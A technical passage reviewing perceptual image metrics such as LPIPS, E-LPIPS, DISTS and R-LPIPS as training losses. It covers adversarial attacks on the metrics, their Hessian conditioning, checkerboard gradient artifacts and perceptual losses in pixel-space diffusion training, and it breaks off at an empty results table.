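Across six test sets, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with 69.8% of human choices. Plain pixel distance agreed with 63.2%, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so LPIPS closes about 60% of the gap between pixel distance and human agreement. But the test images came from a fixed list of distortions and existing algorithms, while training a generator involves searching for images with a low loss, which can lead to images unlike any on that list. When the researchers also fitted the classifier's own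 weights to the human choices, agreement rose on the kinds of distortion used for fitting but fell on the outputs of real algorithms.

The LPIPS formula has two possible weaknesses. First, about half the channel weights in the AlexNet version are zero, including 79.7% of those in the first layer, so changes in those channels don't contribute directly to the distance. LPIPS may still register them indirectly, because the channels feed the later layers. Second, the normalisation discards the length of each activation vector, so the distance stays the same if every activation at a position doubles. Where the activations are weak, dividing by a small length magnifies small changes.

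### Two kinds of error

*E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) requires a perceptual distance to be large when people see a large difference between two images, and small when the images look alike to them. A metric that fails the first condition is blind to some visible differences, and one that fails the second is oversensitive to some invisible ones.

A generator can reach a low loss with a visibly wrong output when the metric is blind to the error. The gradient is close to zero in the directions that the metric is blind to, so the loss neither creates nor removes faults there. Faults can instead come from the generator's starting weights, its upsampling layers or another term in the loss, and they remain after training. Adding a pixel term helps against visible faults like these.

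A generator can exploit oversensitivity as well as blindness, even though oversensitivity raises the loss of good images. Outputs seldom match their targets exactly, and when one has a visible fault, the distance can fall steeply in some direction. A faint pattern can then cancel part of the loss caused by the fault without correcting it. Pixel terms do little to prevent such a pattern, as in the linear example earlier. If an output does match its target exactly, any change increases the distance. Oversensitivity then mainly affects training, because differences that nobody can see produce large gradients and the optimiser must take small steps to avoid overshooting.

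### Errors on ordinary images

Both errors can occur without an attacker. In *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022) compared classifier features position by position, as LPIPS does, but without its fitted weights. They drew small test pictures, distorted each one, and checked whether the distorted copy scored closer to the original than deliberately poor alternatives, such as a plain grey square or random pixels.

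The features did well when the researchers swapped black and white in simple patterns, which maximizes the pixel distance, but badly when they moved the only detailed region of an otherwise plain picture. For each of the three classifiers and five pictures, at least one of the poor alternatives scored as closer to the original than the moved copy did. If a generator cannot predict exactly where an object belongs, it might lower such a loss by leaving the object out, much as it can lower a pixel loss by blurring.

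Averaging each channel over the whole picture before comparing solved the problem of moved objects in every case. But it succeeded in only 6 of 15 tests in which the background changed colour or gained stains, while the position-by-position comparison succeeded in 12 of 15. The stains raised the averages of some channels by adding strong activations where there had been almost none.

LPIPS is still sensitive to slight misalignment. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that take both images and text, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 between clean images and their adversarially perturbed versions. Cropping two pixels and resizing the image, which is harmless, gave a slightly larger distance of 0.074, while saving it as a nearly lossless JPEG gave 0.006. When a generator's LPIPS improves by a few hundredths, better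 alignment may account for all of the improvement.

### Searching for the worst images

To find out how large the errors can get, Kettunen and colleagues optimised images directly. Their first attack pulls a source image $a$ towards an unrelated image $b$ while LPIPS continues to rate it as close to $a$. The second pushes the LPIPS distance up as far as possible while keeping the pixels close to $a$:

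$$\min_x\|x-b\|_2^2\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ d(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

$$\max_x\,d(a,x)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \|a-x\|_2^2\le\varepsilon'$$

In the first attack, the limit $\varepsilon$ was the LPIPS distance between the source and a slightly noisy copy of it, called the anchor. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the attacked images were on average 16.2 times as far from the source in pixel distance as the anchor was, over 30 photographs. With the SqueezeNet version, they were 15.2 times as far. Some results looked very different from the source, yet their LPIPS distance from it was no greater than the anchor's.

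The second attack produced images that looked almost the same as their sources. With VGG, the LPIPS distance between the attacked images and their sources rose to 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the dataset. With SqueezeNet, it rose to 1.74 times that average.

Both results show what a determined attacker can do with one image at a time. Kettunen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary training, in which the image was not optimised to fool the metric. They took ten copies of a photograph, each with different random noise, and searched for the single image with the smallest total squared distance to all ten. A sensible answer would look like the copies. Under pixel distance, the answer is their average, in which the noise cancels out. Under LPIPS, the result looked even less like the copies than that average did, and the same happened with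 ten slightly shifted copies. The optimiser had settled at a local minimum, so the image was a good match by LPIPS but would not look like one to people.

### Flat and steep directions

The researchers next measured how LPIPS responds to very small changes. The distance from an image $x_0$ to itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so for a small change $v$ the distance is approximately

$$d(x_0,x_0+v)\approx\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv .$$

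$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the distance. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the distance along one pattern of pixel changes. Adding a pattern with a near-zero eigenvalue to the image barely increases the distance, while adding one with a very large eigenvalue increases it a great deal, even when the pattern is faint.

A 400 by 400 colour image has 480,000 eigenvalues, too many to compute, so Kettunen and colleagues estimated the largest and smallest on ten images, scaling the results so that the average eigenvalue was 1. The largest was about 4,540 for LPIPS and 375 for E-LPIPS, their more robust version. The smallest, estimated on images of 64 by 64 pixels, was 0.0000055 for LPIPS and 0.0086 for E-LPIPS. At that size, the condition number, which is the ratio of largest to smallest, was about 112 million for LPIPS and 25,600 for E-LPIPS. Random transformations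 make the smallest eigenvalues hard to estimate, so the E-LPIPS figures at that size come from a simplified version with 256 fixed transformations. Larger sets gave better results, so the full version may have an even lower condition number.

For the same LPIPS or E-LPIPS distance, a change in the flattest direction can be larger than one in the steepest by a factor equal to the square root of the condition number. This factor is about 10,600 for LPIPS and 160 for E-LPIPS. This difference is the local counterpart of the two attacks, the first of which moves the image along flat directions and the second along steep ones.

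A large condition number also slows gradient descent. If the step is too big for the steepest direction, the optimiser overshoots there and the error grows. With a step of one over the largest eigenvalue, the error in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks at each step by the factor

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\max}} .$$

Reducing an error in the flattest direction to 37% of its starting size takes about as many steps as the condition number, or 112 million steps for LPIPS and 25,600 for E-LPIPS. Training runs of tens of thousands of steps would barely reduce such an error under LPIPS. These counts are only a guide, because real training adjusts a generator's weights instead of pixels, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps. They still suggest that a fault in a flat direction can remain after training even though the loss for it is never exactly zero.

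A squared pixel term adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. If that amount were 1% of the average eigenvalue, the smallest would rise from almost zero to 0.01, and the condition number of LPIPS would fall from 112 million to roughly 60,000. The largest eigenvalue would barely change, so a small pixel term can greatly reduce the loss's blindness in flat directions but not its oversensitivity in steep ones.

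### Averaging over random transformations

E-LPIPS is LPIPS averaged over random changes to its input. Before each comparison, the method applies the same random transformation $T$ to both images:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb E_T\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\big]$$

The transformation shifts the images by up to seven pixels, may flip them or swap their axes, reorders and darkens the colour channels, and sometimes shrinks the images by a factor of up to eight. A pattern that cancels a visible fault at one alignment and scale usually fails at another. Kettunen and colleagues also changed the network. They compared activations at every convolutional layer, and the pixels themselves, instead of only the last layer at each resolution. They replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small window, with average pooling, and added dropout, which sets a random 1% of activations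 to zero.

To see what each change contributed, they repeated the first attack while adding the changes one after another:

| Version of the metric | Distance reached, in anchor distances |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG-16 | 16.3 |
| All layers and average pooling added | 14.5 |
| Shifts, rotations and swaps added | 10.8 |
| Colour changes added | 6.3 |
| Several scales added | 4.6 |
| Dropout added | 3.0 |

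Every change helped. Colour changes brought the largest drop, but each figure depends on the changes already in place, so the table can't show which change would help most on its own. In the second attack, E-LPIPS held the distance to 0.63 times the dataset average, compared with 3.12 times for LPIPS with VGG. The attacked images also looked more different from their sources at the same pixel distance, as images with a larger metric score should.

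One evaluation of the metric takes only about 10% longer than LPIPS with VGG, or 20% longer when gradients are computed, and a single random transformation per training step is generally enough. Measuring the distance between two particular images accurately requires averaging over 300 or more transformations. The metric's agreement with human choices was 69.2%, between the 68.7% and 70.1% that the researchers measured for the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS, so the added robustness did not make it less accurate.

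Kettunen and colleagues then used both metrics to train a network of 10 million weights, once to remove noise from photographs and once to enlarge them fourfold. E-LPIPS gave consistently better results, but the differences were not large on average, whereas the attacks had shown a fivefold difference. This makes sense if, as argued earlier, a generator can't tailor a separate pattern to each image the way an attacker can. The clearer benefit was reliability, because with some network designs, training on LPIPS occasionally settled on strange solutions, which never happened with E-LPIPS.

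### Why the defence works here but not for classifiers

Random transformations had already failed as a defence for classifiers, because an attacker who knows about them can average the gradient over many transformations and use that average in the attack. Kettunen and colleagues attacked E-LPIPS this way, so their results do not depend on keeping the defence secret. E-LPIPS resisted the attack better, which they attribute to the number of values an attacker has to control. They argue that fooling a classifier only takes a change in the values of its output layer, while fooling the metric takes a change in all the convolutional features.

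This explanation fits the first attack fairly well, because the attacker has to change the image a lot while keeping almost every weighted feature unchanged under every transformation. It doesn't explain why the transformations also helped against the second attack. The distance is a sum of squares, so a large change in a few features is enough to raise it. Plain LPIPS also compares features throughout the network, and both attacks succeeded against it, so the number of features can't be a sufficient explanation.

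Some of the contrast may come from how each field measures success. An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes, whereas these tests measured how far a distance moved. A distance of 0.63 is much better than 3.12, but it still places a slightly altered photograph more than half as far from its source as an unrelated photograph. Kettunen and colleagues call their evidence for the explanation preliminary and claim no theoretical guarantee.

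### Attacks that carry over to other metrics

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether an attack could reverse a metric's ranking of two images, a yes-or-no test closer to the one for classifiers. They took 12,227 examples from the LPIPS dataset in which all human raters agreed on which of two distorted patches was closer to the original, then added a faint perturbation to the closer patch to make the metric rank it as more distant. Projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most about 4 of 255 brightness levels, reversed 78% of correct rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet and 88% with VGG, compared with 24% of those by plain pixel distance.

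Training a generator can reward the opposite result, a poor image that scores as close to the target. Ghildyal and Liu also tested this by perturbing the more distant patch. They reversed 59.9% of the correct rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet, with a typical change of only 1.3 brightness levels. This is direct evidence that faint patterns can offset visible faults in the score. The attack was somewhat less effective than the one in the other direction, but 59.9% is still a high rate for a metric used as a training loss.

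Ghildyal and Liu then tested whether perturbations made for one metric also work against others. They attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS by moving pixels very slightly, kept 2,726 successful examples in which they could not see the change, and tested other metrics on them. They also tried 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and both methods together. A last test used 635 examples from a second dataset, PieAPP, which has larger images and clear human preferences. The table gives the share of each metric's correct rankings that the attacks reversed. SSIM is an older metric that uses a fixed formula to compare the local structure of two images.

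| Metric | Moved pixels | Gradient steps | Both | Gradient steps, PieAPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 4% | 8% | 12% | 0.4% |
| SSIM | 4% | 21% | 26% | 3.7% |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet | 5% | 26% | 35% | 4.3% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 6% | 35% | 43% | 11.4% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 26% | 33% | 1.4% |

Among these metrics, LPIPS with VGG had the most reversals under the combined attack. It differs from the attacked version only in its classifier and fitted weights, so a second version of LPIPS is a poor choice for checking a generator trained on the first. Most of the perturbations still failed to transfer, so an independent metric, especially PieAPP, would catch many of them. But these transfer tests covered only perturbations that raise the distance. Perturbations that lower it matter more for a generator, and they may transfer better or worse.

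E-LPIPS resisted the full-knowledge gradient attack better than LPIPS with VGG on both datasets, but moving pixels reversed 21% of its rankings, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG. Its random transformations may be partly responsible for these reversals, because a score averaged over too few of them fluctuates and can reverse a ranking by chance.

More recent attacks cover a wider range of metrics. *SEGA* (2025) describes a transferable attack on quality models that score an image without a reference, and it needs no access to the attacked model's weights. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) attacks the reference image, which changes both comparisons in a ranking at once. A generator controls only its own output, so it is in a weaker position than that attacker. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026)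 reports nine quality measures for its images because individual measures can disagree and optimisation can attack them.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

Some of the faint patterns come from the way a network shrinks an image. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced one cause to strided convolutions, which move a filter more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixel 3 contributes to two outputs and pixel 2 to only one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels contribute to four outputs and others to only one. If the filter's weights are similar, the gradient is up to four times larger at the pixels that contribute to four outputs, and these pixels form a regular grid. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide that move four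 pixels at a time, so each filter covers a given pixel between four and nine times.

Choosing a filter width that divides evenly by the step does not solve the problem. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with a two-by-two filter that moves two pixels at a time and has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every two-by-two block and 1 at the other three, whatever the image contains. In the extreme case of a one-by-one filter with the same step, found in the common ResNet classifiers, only a quarter of the pixels receive any gradient through that layer.

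VGG-16 shrinks images by max pooling instead. Only the largest activation in each window affects the output, so the others receive no gradient and can change freely as long as they stay smaller. Kettunen and colleagues cite these blind spots as a reason to use average pooling. Odena and colleagues believe that max pooling also causes a second, less regular kind of high-frequency pattern in gradients. Max pooling may have contributed to the cross-hatching in Johnson and colleagues' super-resolution images, since their feature loss used VGG-16.

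These patterns appear even when the gradient is computed correctly, because the loss network's score depends more on some pixels than on their neighbours. A small step along the gradient still lowers the loss. Odena and colleagues suggested that concentrating the gradient on a few pixels could make adversarial examples worse, but did not test this.

They did test whether the patterns reach a generator's output, using a GAN whose generator had no built-in tendency towards or against checkerboards. The images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer moved its filters two pixels at a time, but only a very mild one with an ordinary first layer. The generator can also cause checkerboards itself. Many generators enlarge images with transposed convolutions, which spread each value over a small square, and uneven overlap between the squares produces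 a checkerboard even before training. Enlarging the image by copying neighbouring pixels and then applying an ordinary convolution removed the pattern, including in style transfer, where the loss comes from a frozen network. The unusual failures under LPIPS in Kettunen and colleagues' training runs also occurred with transposed convolutions, which would make sense if the generator tends to produce such patterns and the loss does little to remove them.

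Random shifts reduce the patterns that come from the loss network. In Herdt and colleagues' example, averaging over the four possible alignments gives every pixel all four weights in turn, so the gradient becomes 0.5 everywhere and the checkerboard disappears. E-LPIPS draws its shifts evenly from zero to seven pixels in each direction, which covers every alignment for steps of two, four and eight pixels. This is probably part of why the shifts helped in the ablation.

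Averaging inside the network can be much more damaging than shifting its input. When Herdt and colleagues averaged over the four alignments at each strided convolution after the first, the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-34, fell from 73.3% to 53.3%. When they instead trained smoother replacements for the same layers, it fell by only 0.2 points. They left the first strided layer unchanged because they were studying gradients at hidden layers to explain classifiers' decisions. A loss network would need a replacement there too, since the generator receives the gradient at the pixels.

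A network used to compare images can miss artifacts caused by a type of layer it shares with the network whose activations were used to reconstruct them. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) tested this by using gradient descent to reconstruct images from one network's activations and a second network to compare them with the originals. The reconstructions scored relatively better when both networks had strided convolutions than when only the first did. The researchers therefore also used comparison networks that shrink images by max pooling or smooth interpolation.

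## Choosing and hardening a perceptual loss

A metric that agrees well with human ratings does not reliably make a good perceptual loss, and a more accurate classifier does not reliably supply better features for one. Pihlgren and colleagues compared 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs as loss networks, each at four depths, on four tasks: measuring similarity, super-resolution, dividing a picture into its objects, and compressing pictures into short codes. Higher accuracy on ImageNet did not mean better results, and VGG networks without batch normalisation, an older design, did best. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of classifier. Late layers, the usual choice when reusing a trained network, had no general advantage.

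### Six loss networks for one generator

In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perceptual metric's accuracy predicts how well it works as a loss. They built six metrics that used the same formula with different networks. Three of the networks were convolutional (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt), and two were transformers (Swin-T and CLIP's image encoder), which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The sixth was an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. The researchers measured accuracy as each metric's average rank correlation with human ratings on four datasets.

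They then used each metric to train SwinIR, a super-resolution network, to enlarge images fourfold. Every run began with 100,000 steps on the absolute pixel difference and continued for 400,000 steps on one of four losses: the perceptual loss alone, or combined with a pixel term, an adversarial term, or both. The perceptual term had weight 1, the pixel term 0.01 and the adversarial term 0.005. Four neural networks that rate an image without a reference scored the results from 1 to 100, and the table gives the average. For comparison, a generator trained only on pixels scored 51.98 and the original photographs 64.36.

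| Loss network | Correlation with human ratings | Perceptual loss alone | Pixel term added | Adversarial term added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 58.83 | 61.80 | 62.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 56.73 | 62.12 | 62.53 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 59.16 | 61.64 | 61.11 |
| Swin-T | 0.750 | 57.85 | 55.10 | 61.87 | 62.05 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 | 52.86 | 61.99 | 60.79 |
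| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 57.91 | 55.71 | 57.86 |

With the perceptual loss alone, the random network was the least accurate metric but the second-best loss. CLIP was only a little more accurate than the random network, and the generator trained with it scored almost ten points below the one trained on pixels. Across all six networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and the generator's score was only 0.2. The random network may have done well because it never learned to discard details that don't help classify an image, so its features may still respond to most of them.

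Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the pixel term adds little, which is true for VGG-16. But the term raised CLIP's score by nearly 11 points, so it seems to help most when the loss network is weakest.

The scores call for some caution because no people rated the generated images. The two networks with the highest scores in the first column of results, VGG-16 and its random version, both left visible checkerboard patterns in the images, and adding a pixel term to VGG-16 barely reduced them. The scoring networks evidently did not penalise this fault much. They also gave conflicting scores to the generator trained with CLIP and a pixel term. LIQE rated its images highest of the six, at 66.11, while MANIQA rated them lowest, at 38.67. LIQE relies on a network that matches images to text, so it may share some of CLIP's errors. It also rated images from several generators trained with an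 adversarial term slightly above the original photographs.

### When the discriminator takes over

The adversarial term almost eliminated the differences between the trained networks. All five generators ended between 61.6 and 62.1, including the one trained with CLIP, which gained 20 points. The checkerboards also became much fainter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask whether better perceptual metrics still matter when training includes a discriminator.

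The perceptual term still seems to matter once a discriminator is added, since the generator trained with the random network then scored two points lower. A discriminator rewards realistic images whether or not they match the target, so the perceptual term presumably has to be good enough to preserve the content. With all three terms, the generators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the accuracy of the metrics. But the five trained networks were within 1.8 points of each other, and six networks tested on one generator are too few to establish a trend.

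The choice of discriminator had about as large an effect. With VGG-16 as the loss network and all three terms in use, a VGG-16 discriminator gave 62.09 and a ResNet-50 discriminator 63.54. Scoring each local patch separately instead of the whole image raised these figures to 62.61 and 63.92. ResNet-50 also kept working at a higher adversarial weight, whereas training collapsed with DINOv2, a transformer.

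Conversely, a discriminator that trains a generator well does not make a good metric. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a perceptual metric on the features of a ResNet-50 trained as a discriminator. The metric's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.662, compared with 0.667 when the network was untrained and 0.810 when it was trained on ImageNet. They suggest that telling real images from generated ones is too narrow a task to teach a network about other kinds of distortion.

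### Comparing means and covariances

The formula in this experiment comes from DISTS, a metric that Ding and colleagues published in 2020. DISTS takes each channel $j$ of each layer $i$ and computes its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the whole image, together with the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between the two images' versions of the channel. From these it calculates a texture similarity $l$ and a structure similarity $s$:

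$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1},\qquad s=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

$$d(x,y)=1-\sum_{i,j}\big(\alpha_{ij}\,l_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,s_{ij}\big)$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by very small numbers, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ij}$ add up to 1. Layer zero is the image itself, so its three colour channels count as features too.

Including the image makes the metric harder to fool. Subtracting $s$ from 1 gives

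$$1-s=\frac{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-y)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}.$$

At layer zero, the numerator is the mean squared pixel difference after removing any uniform shift in brightness or colour, so DISTS contains a scaled pixel loss. The structure term is zero only if the images differ by a constant in each colour channel, and the texture term only if their means agree. As long as both terms have positive weight, only identical images have a distance of zero. LPIPS lacks this guarantee because max pooling and normalisation can give two different images the same features. In the Hessian discussed above, the pixel-like part of DISTS raises the curvature in the directions where a network's features change least.

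The texture term also makes DISTS less sensitive to small movements. A patch of grass whose blades have shifted has nearly the same channel means as before, so $l$ hardly changes. The structure term compares the images position by position, so it does change. The fitted weights determine how much each term counts.

But the guarantee at zero loss does not prevent artifacts. All six metrics that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested include the image at layer zero, and the VGG-16 version still produced checkerboards. The layer-zero terms can be weak compared with the rest of the sum. When the researchers fitted the weights to human ratings, they required each layer-zero weight to be only 0.02 or more, as in the original DISTS procedure.

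Wu, Dong and Wei (2026), in *TUDSR*, nevertheless chose DISTS over LPIPS for a super-resolution model built on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. They say LPIPS can introduce artifacts, particularly when a diffusion model trains against a discriminator, and that DISTS handles geometric distortion and brightness changes better. They compute DISTS on both the images and their edge maps, then add a discriminator and an absolute pixel difference.

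On RealSR, a set of real photographs, the paper's model had the best FID of the ten models compared (111.4, against 123.5 for the next best) but the second-worst LPIPS score. Other models may do better on LPIPS partly because they trained on it. We can't tell how much the change of loss helped, because the ablations compare ways of enlarging an image in stages, not DISTS with LPIPS. The low-pass filter in the discriminator may also have suppressed artifacts.

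### Training the metric against attacks

Researchers have successfully trained generators with DISTS. They have designed other metrics specifically to resist attacks, usually for tasks such as image retrieval and content filtering, but training with a metric that resists attacks will not necessarily produce a better generator.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied adversarial training to LPIPS. As in ordinary LPIPS, the metric compares two distorted patches $x_0$ and $x_1$ with an original $x$, and a small network $g$ turns the two distances into a prediction of the human choice $h$. During training, an attack also changes $x_0$ to make the prediction as wrong as possible:

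$$\min_{w,\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big[g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the channel weights, $\theta$ for the weights of $g$, and $\delta$ for the change to the patch. The attack raises the distance between $x_0$ and the original if people preferred $x_0$, and lowers it if they preferred $x_1$. Training therefore covers the changes that matter most for a generator, those that make a poor image seem closer to its target, but only up to the size limit $\varepsilon$.

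The improvement was small. Across the six kinds of distortion in the LPIPS dataset, average agreement with human choices was 69.8% for ordinary LPIPS and 69.2% for R-LPIPS. When projected gradient descent changed each value of $x_0$ by up to 8 brightness levels, agreement fell to 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS. When it attacked both patches, agreement fell to 58.7% and 62.5%. Adversarial training thus prevented about a quarter of the lost agreement in the first attack and a third in the second. It also lowered agreement on clean images by 0.6 points on average, and by 3.6 points for traditional distortions such as noise and blur.

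The gain may have been so small because the method adjusts the channel weights and the small network $g$ but leaves the classifier's filters unchanged. If a channel responds strongly to invisible changes, the method can reduce that channel's weight but cannot change how the channel responds.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also ran a test whose results are harder to interpret. They changed photographs by up to 5% of the brightness range to maximise the measured distance from the original. Nearly all the attacked photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, a level at which earlier work suggests people can see the difference. With R-LPIPS, the distances stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself. But the two metrics have different scales. Halving every channel weight in LPIPS would divide every distance by four, which would also keep the attacked images below 0.5 without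 making the metric more robust. The ranking test avoids this problem because a change of scale affects the distances for both patches equally.

The same issue arises in their experiments on two classifiers trained to resist attacks within an LPIPS distance of 0.5. When the researchers measured the distance with R-LPIPS instead, accuracy under attack fell from 2–27% to 0–4%. They present this as a way to make stronger attacks. For a loss, though, it would be a warning sign if R-LPIPS allowed larger visible changes at the same distance, because a metric can become less sensitive to invisible changes by becoming less sensitive to all changes.

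### Guarantees from a Lipschitz bound

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against attacks that differ from those in training. A Lipschitz constant does. Suppose that a metric's distance has a constant of $K$ with respect to each of its two images, and that $x_0$ is closer to the original than $x_1$ by a margin $m$:

$$m=d(x,x_1)-d(x,x_0)$$

As with a classifier, no change to $x_0$ shorter than the margin divided by the constant, $m/K$, can reverse the ranking. A change to the original image affects both distances, so it must have a length of at least $m/(2K)$ to reverse the ranking. These limits hold for every possible attack.

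*LipSim* (2023) builds a metric this way. Its network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does the cosine similarity it uses to compare the features of two images. The paper demonstrates that adversarial attacks work against leading perceptual metrics, including DreamSim. It reports that LipSim resists attacks in practice as well as in theory, and that it retrieves images with similar content even when the query image has been attacked.

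The guarantee covers only visually small changes. If $K$ is 1 and the margin is 0.1, it covers changes with a Euclidean length below 0.1. That includes a change of 25 brightness levels to a single value, but not the invisible change in the earlier linear example, which changed every value by one level and was fifteen times as long as the margin allows. The metric may well resist such a change anyway, but the bound does not prove that it will.

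A small Lipschitz constant also protects only against oversensitivity, by preventing the distance from rising too steeply, and not against insensitivity. A network that produces the same features for every image has a constant of zero, the best possible, but the distance it gives between any two images is also zero. A loss network therefore needs a minimum slope as well, so that visible faults always increase the loss. The pixel term in a composite loss, or the image channels in DISTS, can supply it.

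### Why robust networks have more useful gradients

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* bases its metric on a network that is already robust, a CLIP model fine-tuned on adversarial examples without labels. The metric is the distance between two images' features in that model. The paper reports that it outperformed existing metrics without any fitting to human choices. After fitting, it matched the best metrics on clean images and remained resistant to attack. In a test on filtering explicit images, a small perturbation completely defeated ordinary metrics, while the robust one maintained high accuracy.

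The robust features also made it easier to see what the metric measures. The researchers searched for images whose features were similar to those of a given image, and the results showed which images the metric treats as alike. With an ordinary network, this kind of search can end in an image that looks like noise, as with the adversarial examples described earlier. If a search through pixels leads to meaningful images, the gradient that guides it must contain some information about the image's content.

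A linear classifier shows why adversarial training has this effect. Let the class $c$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier decide by the sign of $w\cdot x$, with pixel values centred on zero. Let $m_i$ be the average of $c\,x_i$, which measures how strongly pixel $i$ indicates the correct class. An attacker who can move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ reduces the correct class's score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If each weight has the same sign as $m_i$, the average score under attack is

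$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\big(|m_i|-\varepsilon\big).$$

Any pixel with $|m_i|$ below $\varepsilon$ lowers this total, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. Ordinary training has no $\varepsilon$ in the sum, so every pixel with even a faint connection to the class can contribute. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is $w$, which in an ordinary classifier combines thousands of faint cues and can look like noise. In a robust classifier, it keeps only the places where the classes differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Deep networks are not linear, but adversarial training affects them in the same way. Raising a robust network's score takes a larger change than those it was trained to resist, and changes of that size are more likely to alter the visible content.

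Classifier guidance put this to the test with diffusion models. The method steers a finished diffusion model towards a class $c$ by adding a classifier's gradient at every step of noise removal:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, which makes the noisy image $x_t$ more realistic, and a classifier that can handle noisy images supplies the second. An attacker would change the image in the same direction as the second term, so this term may raise an ordinary classifier's confidence in the class without making the image look more like that class. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) trained the classifier adversarially. They reported more intelligible gradients and better images by several measures, and people they surveyed preferred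 the results to those from an ordinary classifier.

People judged the images, so this is better evidence about generation than a test of resistance to attack. But the classifier only steered a model that was already trained, and a generator that trains on a robust loss network has far more opportunity to find the network's remaining errors. Classifier guidance has also become less common. The two pixel-space systems described next use classifier-free guidance, which compares the diffusion model's own predictions with and without the class or prompt.

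### Applying the perceptual loss only at low noise

When diffusion models that generate raw pixels train with a perceptual loss, the usual practice in 2026 is to keep a pixel loss throughout and add the perceptual term only when the noise is not too strong. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) describes pixel MeanFlow, which turns noise into an image in a single step. During training, the network receives a mixture of a photograph $x$ and noise $\epsilon$,

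$$z_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon,$$

and predicts a clean image. The perceptual loss applies only when $t$ is at most 0.8, or 0.6 in the longest runs.

The paper sets this limit because predictions at high noise are too blurry. When a mixture is mostly noise, many different photographs could have produced it, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. A perceptual loss would compare this blurred average with one sharp photograph whose details the network cannot infer. The gradient could then lead the network to invent texture that happens to reduce the feature distance. An average of many photographs is also unlike the images VGG was trained on, so VGG's features may be less reliable for it.

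On ImageNet, perceptual losses lowered FID from 9.56 with the pixel loss alone to 5.62 with LPIPS, and to 3.53 with a second perceptual loss based on the classifier ConvNeXt-V2. FID also uses a classifier's features, so it may exaggerate the gain. Before computing the perceptual losses, the method takes the same random crop from both images and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The paper treats this as data augmentation. It also resembles the random shifts and scales of E-LPIPS, and may make the loss network harder to exploit for the same reasons.

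Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*, tested perceptual losses on a text-to-image model with 1.1 billion parameters. Following PixelGen, they applied the perceptual term only when noise made up less than 70% of the mixture. Given how often they sampled each noise level, the term was active for about half of the training examples. They weighted LPIPS at 0.1 and losses based on DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 (another network trained on images and text) at 0.01.

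They also trained with each perceptual loss alone. The table gives the Fréchet distance, computed on DINOv2 features instead of the Inception features used in FID. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones in those features, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones. LILIE is their own loss.

| Training loss | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall |
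|---|---|---|---|
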